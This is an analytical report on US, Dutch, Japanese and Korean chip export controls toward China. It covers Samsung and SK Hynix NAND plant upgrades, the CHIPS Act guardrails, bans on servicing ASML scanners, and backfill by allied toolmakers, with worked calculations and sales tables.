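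The NAND upgrades of 2026 are even harder to classify. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to 286-layer chips under a project it calls "Monami". It is targeting 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix plans to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. Both companies confirmed to Reuters that upgrades were under way in close consultation with Washington. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) had reported in August that the companies were raising equipment spending at these plants through 2027.

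Samsung said it was neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities. Measured in wafers, that can be true. But if the area and storage of each cell stay the same, a wafer's capacity rises in proportion to the number of layers:

increase in storage per wafer (%) = (new layers ÷ old layers − 1) × 100

Moving from 192 layers to 240 therefore adds 25 per cent to the storage on each wafer, and moving from 200 to 286 adds 43 per cent. A converted plant could supply much more memory without starting more wafers.

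Measuring capacity by the number of machines gives a different result again. When a plant upgrades to chips with more layers, it has to deposit more films and etch deeper holes, so each wafer spends longer in the equipment. The plant may then need more machines to process the same number of wafers. A licensing officer who sees an order for extra etching machines cannot tell from the order alone whether they will maintain wafer output after an upgrade or increase it.

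In August 2025 BIS had ruled out upgrades, yet people familiar with the matter told Reuters that SK Hynix had permission to make chips of up to 240 layers at Dalian. They said the company might also ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers there, as reported by 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for either company's upgrade had US approval. Some of the machines could be Japanese and may not need an American licence. Still, if the sources are right about the 240-layer permission, BIS has been applying its policy less strictly than it announced.

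### The CHIPS Act guardrails

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip plants in the United States, and companies that take the money must accept limits on what they do in China. These "guardrails" are terms of a funding agreement, so they bind only companies that have one. They apply regardless of where a plant's machines come from, so a company cannot avoid them by buying Japanese equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix both signed agreements in December 2024, Samsung for up to $4.745 billion towards its plants in Texas and SK Hynix for up to $458 million towards a plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory.

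For ten years after the award, the recipient and its affiliated companies may not take part in a significant transaction that materially expands chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, sets out the limits:

- An existing plant that makes advanced chips may increase its capacity by up to 5 per cent over the ten years.
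- An existing plant that makes older chips may increase it by up to 10 per cent.
- A new plant counts as a material expansion whatever its size, although there is an exception for plants that make older chips mainly for the local market.

The dividing line for NAND is 128 layers, as in the export rules, so Xi'an and Dalian fall under the stricter limit.

The definition of an expansion was the most contested part of the rule. In its March 2023 proposal, the Commerce Department counted any "physical space or equipment" that raised capacity. Companies feared this would cover the new machines that every plant routinely buys. The final rule of September 2023 counts only increases from adding a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space. The department said the 5 per cent threshold would cover even modest expansions but allow routine equipment upgrades. It did not adopt the 10 per cent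 limit that South Korea had requested for advanced chips.

The September wording also defined expansion in terms of an "existing facility", which suggested that a company could build a new plant in China without breaking the rule. The department corrected this three months later in the Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

Suppose a subsidised company owns a NAND plant in China, and its agreement records the plant's capacity as 1.2 million wafer starts a year. Because the plant makes advanced chips, the company may expand that capacity by no more than 5 per cent, or 60,000 wafers a year, over the decade. In the third year it builds a cleanroom that adds 36,000, or 3 per cent. In the seventh year it wants to add a production line for another 36,000. The rule counts a series of additions as one expansion, so the new line would bring the total to 72,000,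 or 6 per cent, and exceed the limit.

The company has to notify the Commerce Secretary before making such a transaction. If it breaks the limit, the government can take back the whole subsidy (a "clawback"), not just a share that reflects the 12,000 wafers above the threshold. If the plant made older chips, its limit would be 120,000 wafers a year and both additions would be allowed.

If the same company instead converts its lines from 192 layers to 240 without adding space, it ships about a quarter more storage but still starts 1.2 million wafers a year, so it has not expanded under the guardrails. It would still need an export licence for any American machines, however, and BIS could refuse one because the conversion is an upgrade.

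### The dispute over Dalian and New York

SK Hynix completed a second building at Dalian, called Mod B, in 2023, but left it without equipment because the memory market was in a slump. By 2026 demand from AI data centres had created a shortage, and Solidigm wanted to equip the building with American machines.

It tied this request to new plants in the United States, which the Trump administration wanted. Solidigm was considering two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, that would cost about $45 billion and might eventually cost $100 billion. The company argued that it needed higher production in Dalian to help pay for them. In October, Reuters reported that Solidigm had made approval for Dalian a condition of building in the United States.

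Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler met Solidigm's co-chief executive in late August and appeared eager to reach an agreement, according to a person quoted in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Nearly ten meetings followed, and the company drafted several versions of its applications. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, but it waited for Commerce to act first. In late October Kessler still said he did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand capacity, though his department never formally refused the licence.

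"No capacity expansion is being sought for the Dalian Mod B," SK Hynix told Reuters, adding that it was installing equipment there with US authorisation. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, explains that the company saw this as putting machines into an existing cleanroom rather than building a new facility.

The denial makes sense if capacity means the output a site was designed for. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) rule takes a similar approach. It allows some plants still under construction to count as existing ones and leaves each plant's starting capacity to its funding agreement. If SK Hynix's agreement included Mod B at its full design capacity, the company could fill the building without breaching the guardrails. But filling an empty cleanroom adds output, and the company itself argued for the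 licence on the grounds that Dalian would produce and earn more. Filling Mod B is therefore an expansion under an export control meant to limit how much advanced memory China can produce.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* reported that Solidigm had abandoned the New York site. The additional licences for Dalian had still not arrived. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul regretted that the administration "could not clear a path to support this investment".

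The missing licences were probably not the only cause. One of Reuters' sources also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market. In October an analyst at TechInsights had said NAND prices were seven times their mid-2023 level and supply would stay tight for years. Prices then fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce forecast a surplus in 2027. SK Hynix had already suspended plans to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, which could have raised money for the plants. A federal tax credit for chip factories was also due to expire at the end of the year. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) quotes the local county executive as saying Solidigm "just couldn't get everything they needed in place".

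It is also uncertain how badly SK Hynix needed Dalian's revenue, since it was reporting record earnings. It had large investments to make in South Korea as well, but it may have linked the Dalian and American projects partly as a bargaining tactic. If so, the tactic failed, because Washington gave up a large investment in American chipmaking, at least for now, rather than let more American machines into Dalian.

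### Korean law, high-bandwidth memory and the debate in Seoul

South Korea's own export controls give it little say in these decisions. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits for strategic items on a list that largely follows Wassenaar and the other control regimes. The government can also restrict unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons. Seoul can go beyond the regimes, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it extended its controls to hundreds of unlisted products bound for Russia and Belarus, but it has not done anything comparable for chipmaking equipment bound for China.

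Another Korean law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, affects the plants more directly. It covers "national core technologies", which include advanced methods for making DRAM and NAND. A company needs the government's approval to transfer such technology abroad if it developed the technology with public money, and otherwise must report the transfer in advance. Samsung may therefore have to satisfy both the Korean and American governments before it takes a new process to Xi'an. Unlike the American controls, the Korean law is meant to protect Korea's lead over all foreign competitors, including American ones.

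The controls also affect Samsung and SK Hynix as sellers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They make it in South Korea, but in December 2024 BIS restricted HBM exports to China and used the foreign direct product rule to cover stacks made abroad. Samsung had more to lose because it was selling older types of HBM to Chinese customers, while SK Hynix sold most of its output to Nvidia. The boom in American demand has since made those Chinese sales easier to give up. It has also given Seoul some leverage, since American AI companies depend on Korean memory. But SK Hynix's best customers are American, so it has strong reason to avoid a serious quarrel with the government that regulates them.

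For years South Korean governments said they relied on the United States for security and on China for trade. President Lee Jae-myung said in Washington on 25 August 2025 that the country could no longer do this. Four days later, BIS announced the end of VEU status. The timing was awkward for Koreans who favoured closer alignment with the United States, because Washington appeared to be making cooperation more burdensome just as Seoul had accepted it in principle.

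Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, an opinion article in Asia Times, argues that Washington is placing heavy commercial burdens on South Korean companies whose investment it needs. Lee notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, urged the companies to resist and accused Washington of "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". China has an obvious interest in widening the rift, but the complaint may still be valid. Those in Seoul who favour accommodation reply that the companies' plants at home also depend on American technology, so an open fight over Dalian could put much more at risk. So far the South Korean government has been cautious, as it was over Chip 4, seeking exceptions for its companies and avoiding a public stand against the controls.

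### Capacity in China or customers for YMTC

American officials have reason to worry about foreign-owned plants in China because Beijing could take control of them in a conflict, and would gain more from the more advanced ones. Engineers and local suppliers also learn from working with the newest machines. But the plants may not be the main route for technology leaks. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in cases that involved know-how from South Korea itself.

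Restrictions on Korean plants, however, risk helping their Chinese competitors. Figures for China's NAND market from the research firm Omdia show how fast this could happen.

| Supplier | Share of China's NAND market, 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |

YMTC, the leading Chinese NAND maker, overtook Samsung. The two Korean companies together lost 5.5 percentage points, about half of what YMTC gained, so other suppliers must have lost the rest. This suggests that the limits on Korean plants explain at most part of the change. Chinese customers also have political reasons to buy from a domestic supplier, and a single quarter may not represent the year. But YMTC has grown despite being on the American Entity List since 2022, and it will be harder to replace once customers have designed its chips into their products.

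The technology comparison is a stronger argument against the ban on upgrades. YMTC mainly sells chips with 160 and 232 layers, and it makes a small number with 294. Keeping Dalian at 192 layers would therefore deny China only what a Chinese company can already make, while leaving SK Hynix with higher costs than YMTC. The reported ceiling of 240 layers for Dalian, just above YMTC's 232, looks like a reasonable compromise, though BIS has not said how it chose the figure. The ceiling would have to rise as YMTC improves.

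The case for filling Mod B is weaker. In a shortage, extra chips from Dalian would mostly go to customers who could not otherwise get them, and would take few sales from YMTC. In the surplus that TrendForce expects for 2027, they could push down prices and cut YMTC's profits, but they would cut SK Hynix's too. In either case, the machines would remain in China for many years.

Washington faces the same choice over Wuxi and CXMT in DRAM, where the stakes are higher because China needs HBM, which is made from DRAM, for AI processors. If Wuxi falls behind, CXMT may win customers whose money and orders help it improve its DRAM and eventually its HBM. But the methods used at Wuxi are also more useful to CXMT than anything at Dalian, so Washington has better grounds for caution over DRAM than over NAND.

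## Servicing and spare parts for machines already in China

A ban on new sales stops a Chinese chipmaker from buying new scanners, but the company can keep making chips with the ones it already owns. A ban on servicing would target those machines. The United States has largely barred American toolmakers from supporting advanced Chinese plants since October 2022, and the MATCH Act would extend a similar ban to allied firms.

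Restrictions on servicing would affect many machines. Chinese fabs had acquired about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026, according to an estimate in 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). About 270 were NXT:1980i models, 28 were newer and 45 were the 1970i or older. The estimate adds up imports over the years, so it may include machines that no longer run.

### What servicing involves

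Chipmaking machines need constant upkeep, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at their customers' plants, according to ChinaTalk. The table breaks down their work on an immersion scanner.

| Task | What it involves | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive maintenance | Scheduled checks, cleaning and replacement of worn parts | ASML engineers and the fab's own technicians |
| Calibration | Realigning the lens, sensors and wafer stage | ASML engineers, using ASML software |
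| Consumables | Laser gases, filters and purified water | Gas and materials companies, and the fab itself |
| Spare parts | Laser modules, optics and stage components | Cymer or Gigaphoton for lasers, Zeiss for optics, ASML for most others |
| Software | Fault diagnosis, and corrections when the process changes | ASML |
| Upgrades | Additions that raise speed or accuracy | ASML |

A fab's technicians can do much of the daily upkeep, but they rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair components.

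The light source is an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses from a gas mixture and wears out with use. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply these lasers. A Dutch scanner may therefore need parts that fall under American or Japanese law.

### The American rule on "US persons"

The services control of October 2022 applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and refugees, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to ship or service an item for an advanced Chinese plant even if the item is outside American jurisdiction. The end-use control separately covers American parts, software and technical data going to the same plants.

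Companies reacted within days. Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC and paused support for machines they had already installed. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule.

In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American employed by ASML can service a Dutch scanner in China without a licence under this rule. Applied Materials gained much less, because the company itself is a US person and still needs a licence. Washington would now have to rely mainly on Dutch law or a new claim of jurisdiction to get ASML's engineers out of advanced Chinese plants.

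### What Dutch and Japanese law restrict

Sources disagree about how far the Netherlands and Japan restrict servicing. According to ChinaTalk, both countries let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even if the companies could no longer sell it there. Benson and Linafelter of CSIS write that both governments have taken significant, often discreet steps to restrict toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced fabs.

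The Dutch government requires licences for much of what servicing involves but does not ban it. The first order, published in the Staatscourant in June 2023, already covered specially designed parts and accessories. The current list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), also includes software and technology for the "use" of ASML's 1970i and 1980i. The order adopts the EU's definition of use, which includes installation, maintenance and repair. EU rules exempt the minimum know-how needed to maintain a machine whose export the authorities approved, so this part of the control matters most for machines that ASML shipped before they needed a licence.

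Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, confirmed this reading in October 2024. In her answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*, 2024), she explained that the government controls servicing by controlling exports of specially designed parts, software and technology. She added that licences could still be granted under this requirement. Officials judge each application by the goods, the stated use and the user.

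ASML therefore needs permission to send a specially designed part or a software update to China. An engineer already in China generally needs none to fit a part already in stock there. EU law requires a licence for technical assistance itself only in connection with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In May 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, said the American bill might introduce a licence requirement for maintenance, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). He did not answer the questioner's other question, whether a service ban would force ASML to break its contracts.

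The Dutch order of September 2024, which ASML had called a technical change, mattered more for servicing than for new sales. It put specially designed parts for the 1980i under Dutch licensing, and that model makes up almost four-fifths of China's immersion scanners.

It is harder to tell how officials have used that power. In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold before the Dutch controls took full effect (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). In August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let ASML's service and parts licences for its best immersion machines lapse at the end of the year. Two weeks later the foreign ministry indicated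 that it planned no additional servicing restrictions (Taipei Times, 2024).

The Dutch government does not discuss individual licences, so it may have quietly refused some, as Benson and Linafelter's account implies. But American officials were still complaining about allied backfill in 2025, probably referring partly to repairs the Dutch had permitted. ChinaTalk's account is wrong about Dutch law but may be close to what happens in practice.

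Japan's position is less clear because METI has not explained its treatment of servicing as fully as Klever did. Under Japan's 2023 controls, a Tokyo Electron engineer could probably replace a worn part without a licence if they passed on no design know-how, but sending controlled software to the plant would require one.

### Would a service ban stop advanced production?

Supporters of a service ban argue that advanced Chinese plants depend on foreign toolmakers' support, that China could not replace this support in time, and that the loss would be in advanced chip production. They also think it unfair that allied firms earn money from work that American firms have had to give up.

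Fabs in China depend on foreign servicing, at least for lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML on site. This maintenance matters more with multi-patterning, which tolerates very little misalignment.

YMTC has gained market share in China since American toolmakers withdrew their staff in 2022, which suggests that a plant can survive the loss of some suppliers' support. In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that fabs had kept running after other toolmakers stopped servicing their machines, and that someone else would take over ASML's work at once (观察者网, *光刻机巨头*, 2026). But Fouquet has service revenue to protect, and YMTC never lost all its foreign suppliers, so neither his claim nor YMTC's experience shows that a fab could manage without ASML.

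If foreign toolmakers left China, their engineers would be the easiest part of servicing to replace. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these people to do the same work for higher pay. However, they would no longer have the manufacturer's software updates or the specialists that ASML sends from abroad for some jobs. ASML also warns in its job advertisements that the work requires access to technology controlled under American law, so the engineers may not be free to use everything they know.

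Spare parts would be harder to replace. Beijing RSLaser's light sources might be able to replace those from Cymer and Gigaphoton, but there is little public evidence of how well they would work in ASML's best scanners. Unauthorised suppliers already copy parts from leaked designs. Chinese fabs can also build up stocks before a ban starts and take parts from idle scanners. These sources would help least with the lens and the wafer stage, where a crude copy could make the machine less accurate.

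Parts for older ASML machines have apparently reached Russia despite sanctions. Dutch members of parliament asked about a report of at least 170 such parts, but ministers could not confirm the number, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga (beiden VVD)* (2024). The case shows how hard it is to control small components. It is a weaker guide to immersion scanners, because they are newer and less tolerant of error, and there are fewer second-hand machines to strip for parts.

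The weakest claim is that advanced chips would bear the loss. The same 1980i can print both 28-nanometre chips for cars and the layers of a 7-nanometre processor. If parts ran short, Beijing could reserve them for machines making the processors and let production of ordinary chips fall.

A rough calculation suggests that the most important chips might need few scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies (the individual pieces cut from a wafer) for its AI chips in 2026. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and one in five works, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. If each wafer takes 80 lithography steps, and 12 of those need four exposures instead of one, it needs 116 exposures in total.

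scanners needed = wafers × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per year

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a scanner could in theory make up to 2.4 million exposures a year. At that rate, Huawei's suppliers would need about five scanners to make its AI processors. At a quarter of that rate, they would need about 20, or 6 per cent of the estimated fleet. The real number depends on die size, yield and downtime, and Huawei needs other chips too. But a service ban could disable much of China's fleet and still leave enough scanners for Huawei's AI processors, if the remaining ones stayed accurate.

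If a ban on servicing and spare parts covered only named plants, other Chinese fabs could pass parts to them. Fedasiuk and Torres instead propose restricting servicing based on a machine's technical capability, regardless of who owns it. That would make diversion harder, but it would also cover many scanners that make only ordinary chips.

### How long unsupported machines would run

Published estimates of how long the machines could run without support range from a few months to no definite limit. Evertiq, an electronics trade publication, wrote in 2024 that affected ASML machines would stop working from 2025 once support ended, but did not explain the basis for this claim. A ChinaTalk article cites unnamed experts who think that all the affected machines, including etching and deposition tools, would stop within a year, but the article itself expresses doubt that the fabs would come to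 a halt. The six-month maintenance interval does not show how long a scanner could run, because one that misses a service may keep working with lower accuracy or more frequent faults.

None of these estimates comes from a published test of an immersion scanner that has lost its manufacturer's support. It is more plausible that the machines would decline gradually than that they would all fail at about the same time. Fabs would keep some running with their own engineers and stored parts, but difficult repairs would accumulate and fewer scanners would remain accurate enough for advanced work. Machines with worn lasers might stop within months, while others could last for years.

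Fouquet also argues that servicing lets ASML know the condition of its machines, and that it would lose this influence if it left. This gives governments some reason to allow servicing too, since engineers on site may notice an unauthorised change. But it would justify continued servicing on security grounds only if ASML passed such information to officials or was willing to withhold support from a customer that misused a machine.

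### Service revenue, memory and foreign-owned plants

ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. This was 28 per cent of its revenue and two-thirds more than a year earlier. If China's share of the service business matched its 23 per cent share of machine sales that quarter, servicing and upgrading machines there would have brought in about €760 million, or 6.5 per cent of ASML's total revenue.

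ChinaTalk's statement that servicing in China provides as much as 25 per cent of a company's income is therefore implausible for ASML, because nearly all of ASML's service revenue would have to come from China. Bank of America has estimated that ASML could lose 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue and 16 to 17 per cent of its operating profit, but the scenario it used includes a ban on new immersion scanners as well as on servicing.

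A sudden end to servicing could also hurt memory buyers. Benson and Linafelter warn that it would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML equipment, and push up prices. They wrote in spring 2026, after memory prices had risen by about 90 per cent in a single quarter. The risk has eased for NAND since prices fell in November. Damage to CXMT would help the United States limit China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, but it would also reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM.

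A ban based on the type of machine would also affect Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian unless it exempted them. Even with an exemption, these plants would depend on service networks that had lost most of their Chinese customers. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have to spread the cost of local engineers and parts depots over fewer sites, so they might charge the Korean companies more or take longer to respond, and delays could be expensive.

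## Backfill and the sales of allied toolmakers

American toolmakers have long argued that looser Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese customers move their orders to foreign suppliers, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Both allied and American sales to China rose sharply after the American controls of October 2022, so orders lost by American firms cannot fully explain the allied increase.

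### Telling backfill apart from other sales

Backfill occurs when an allied supplier makes a sale that a control has barred an American supplier from making. If a Chinese toolmaker takes the order instead, the American firm loses just as much, but no ally gains and no allied control could have prevented the sale.

Stockpiling and ordinary competition can also raise allied toolmakers' sales to China without backfill. A Chinese fab that expects a ban on ASML's scanners may order several years' supply at once. No American firm loses business, because none makes such scanners. In ordinary competition, a Chinese maker of simple car chips may choose a Tokyo Electron etching machine over one that Lam Research could legally have sold it.

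Backfill, stockpiling and ordinary competition all raise an allied company's Chinese revenue, so its accounts alone don't show how much each contributed. They also call for different responses. Washington can reduce backfill by persuading allies to match its rules, but long negotiations give Chinese fabs more time to stockpile.

A simple model shows what backfill does to a control. If the control removes American sales worth 100 and allied firms replace a share *b* of them, then:

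sales denied to China = 100 × (1 − *b*)

If American firms lose 100 in sales to China and allied firms replace a share *b* of 0.8, allied firms gain 80 and China goes without only 20. If Chinese firms replace a further share *c*, China goes without 100 × (1 − *b* − *c*).

The value of the missing machines can be a poor guide to the missing chips, however. Suppose a new production line needs ten types of machine, American firms supply all of them, and each type accounts for 10 of the 100. After a ban, allied firms replace nine types completely but cannot make the tenth. By value, *b* is 0.9 and China has lost only a tenth of its purchases. But no wafer can get through the line without the tenth machine, so the fab loses all the capacity it had planned to add. The scarcest type of machine sets the limit:

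share of planned capacity = lowest value, across all types, of (machines available ÷ machines needed)

A fab that cannot buy a machine may use spares, accept a worse Chinese version or change its process. TrendForce expects that restricting a single type of equipment would slow expansion and limit upgrades without immediately halting existing lines.

China uses multi-patterning to get around the ban on EUV scanners, and this increases its need for etching and deposition machines as well as immersion scanners. An effective ban on one type of machine can therefore increase sales of several others, so rising equipment sales to China do not prove that the controls have failed.

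### Sales to restricted Chinese companies

The best evidence on backfill comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for 2022 to early 2025. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The committee assumed the data were accurate, most of the underlying documents are confidential, and the companies' financial years end at different times.

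The committee looked especially at "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment or on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted at the time fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, which implies a loss of about $1 billion a year. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion.

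The committee concluded that allied firms had frustrated the purpose of the American restrictions. But the two allied firms gained at least $2.8 billion, nearly three times what the American firms lost, so most of that gain cannot be backfill. ASML made most of the sales, and its main products have no American equivalent. Tokyo Electron is the more likely source of backfill, because it competes directly with the American firms in etching and deposition. Its $1.23 billion was enough to replace everything they lost, but included some business it already had. For etching and deposition machines, *b* could therefore be anywhere from quite low to almost one.

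The group of restricted companies also grew during the period. BIS added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. If a toolmaker sold YMTC the same amount in 2022 and 2023, almost none of the 2022 sales but all of the 2023 sales would count as sales to a restricted company. Total sales to restricted companies would rise even though YMTC bought no more than before.

American firms could sometimes keep selling to listed companies. The Treasury and Pentagon lists do not require export licences, and BIS approved many applications to supply companies on its own list. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very probably not for advanced chips. Still, American firms kept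 some business they might otherwise have lost to allied toolmakers.

The contrast between American and allied firms almost disappears if the count includes sales to every company that Washington had restricted by February 2025, even if the sale came before the restriction. These companies provided 20 per cent of Lam's and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024, and 19 per cent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. The American firms had made most of these sales before Washington restricted the buyers.

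Between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, possibly including the Huawei-linked memory firm SwaySure, were buying in place of the listed ones. If so, Chinese industry got around the restrictions by using different buyers, without needing an allied seller.

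One of the committee's notes contradicts its main finding. According to the note, American sales to companies restricted at the time of sale grew by 16 per cent over the two years. The committee probably confused this measure with the wider one, but outsiders cannot check this without the companies' data.

### A general rush to buy

Total sales to China are harder to reconcile with large-scale backfill. The table gives each company's 2024 revenue from China, with ASML's converted to dollars at the committee's exchange rate.

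| Company | Revenue from China | Share of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6 billion | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | Roughly 45% |
| Lam Research | $6.3 billion | About 42% |
| Applied Materials and KLA together | $14.3 billion | Just under 40% |
| All five | $38 billion | 39% |

The House Select Committee on the CCP published ASML's percentage and the totals for all five. The other figures are calculated from numbers elsewhere in its report, and rounding could make them wrong by several percentage points. For example, Lam's sales to the wider group of restricted companies made up 25 per cent of its worldwide revenue and 59 per cent of its Chinese revenue, so China must have provided about 42 per cent of its total revenue. The same calculation gives about 26 per cent for the year before.

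The three American firms earned about $20.6 billion from China in 2024, more than the combined $17.4 billion that ASML and Tokyo Electron earned. If backfill had driven the boom, American firms should have lost business as their allied competitors gained it. The American firms might have sold more without the controls, so these figures do not rule out backfill. But the figures fit better with a general rush to buy, during which some advanced fabs replaced American machines with Japanese ones.

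Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so the companies shipped Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. The five firms' combined revenue supports this account. China's share of it rose from about 25 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2024, while revenue from the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to $59 billion.

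Trade statistics cannot settle the question either. China's large share of Japanese equipment sales confirms that it bought heavily, but customs records do not show whether an American firm wanted a given order or could legally have accepted it. They can also miss sales by American firms that ship from factories in countries such as Malaysia.

### Stockpiling scanners

For lithography, stockpiling is a better explanation than backfill. The committee calculated China's share of the machines ASML sold each year, by number.

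| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute used the 2024 share to estimate the number of machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and 70 per cent of that is about 90, worth roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. They blame the slow extension of the Dutch controls, which they say gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. Their estimate uses the same 70 per cent share that the committee reported, so it is not independent evidence of the surge. It also does not show how many machines were stored and how many were installed immediately in new fabs.

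After the Dutch government restricted ASML's better immersion models, Chinese buyers switched to one that was easier to export. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the less restricted NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ASML replaced its own lost sales, and no American competitor was involved.

ASML has offered a less political explanation, which is that it "underserved" China before 2022 and so built up a large backlog of orders there, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. Heise adds that the surge in sales began before the export restrictions tightened, though buyers could already anticipate them. The Dutch government announced its plans to restrict exports of immersion scanners in March 2023, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third.

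A backlog from 2021 and 2022 explains ASML's sales to China less convincingly for 2025. In July of that year ASML forecast that China would provide about 25 per cent of its sales, but the actual share was 33 per cent. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, describes its DUV business in China as "stronger than anticipated". By then Chinese fabs were probably placing new orders, either to expand or to prepare for further restrictions.

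### A fifth or a third of ASML's sales

Published figures for China's recent share of ASML's business range from a fifth to a third, mainly because they refer to different years and different kinds of revenue. ASML sold €24.5 billion of machines in 2025, and servicing and upgrades brought its total sales to €32.7 billion. The often-quoted 33 per cent is China's share of machine sales, as ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* correctly states. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes it as a share of total sales, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of the number of machines sold.

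| Period | China's share of ASML's business | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29% | Reported as total sales, but probably machine sales |
| 2024 | 41% | Machine sales |
| 2024 | 36% | Total sales |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | About 29% | Total sales (estimate) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | Machine sales |
| 2026 | About 20% | Total sales (company forecast) |

The 2025 estimate for total sales adds Chinese service revenue to machine sales. In 2024 ASML's total sales in China exceeded its machine sales there by about €1.3 billion. If service revenue in China stayed at that level or grew as fast as the company's worldwide service business, China accounted for 29 or 30 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025.

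China's share of ASML's machine sales fell by eight percentage points from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the 36 per cent for 2024 with the 33 per cent for 2025 mixes the two measures and makes the decline look like only three points.

China's share of ASML's sales is shrinking in 2026 mainly because ASML is selling much more to everyone else. In October 2025 the company predicted that demand from its Chinese customers would be "significantly lower" in 2026 than in the previous two years. In January 2026 it expected China to provide about 20 per cent of total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, or roughly €7 billion to €8 billion. By October 2026 it still expected the same share, but its forecast for total sales had risen to between €44 billion and €45 billion. Sales to China would then be about €9 billion, only slightly less than in 2025.

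### What the companies could lose

Allied firms gained revenue during the boom, but they could lose much of it if their governments adopt stricter controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite. That is nearly all ASML expects to earn in China this year, so it is best read as an upper limit. The loss would depend on which machines and customers the final rules covered.

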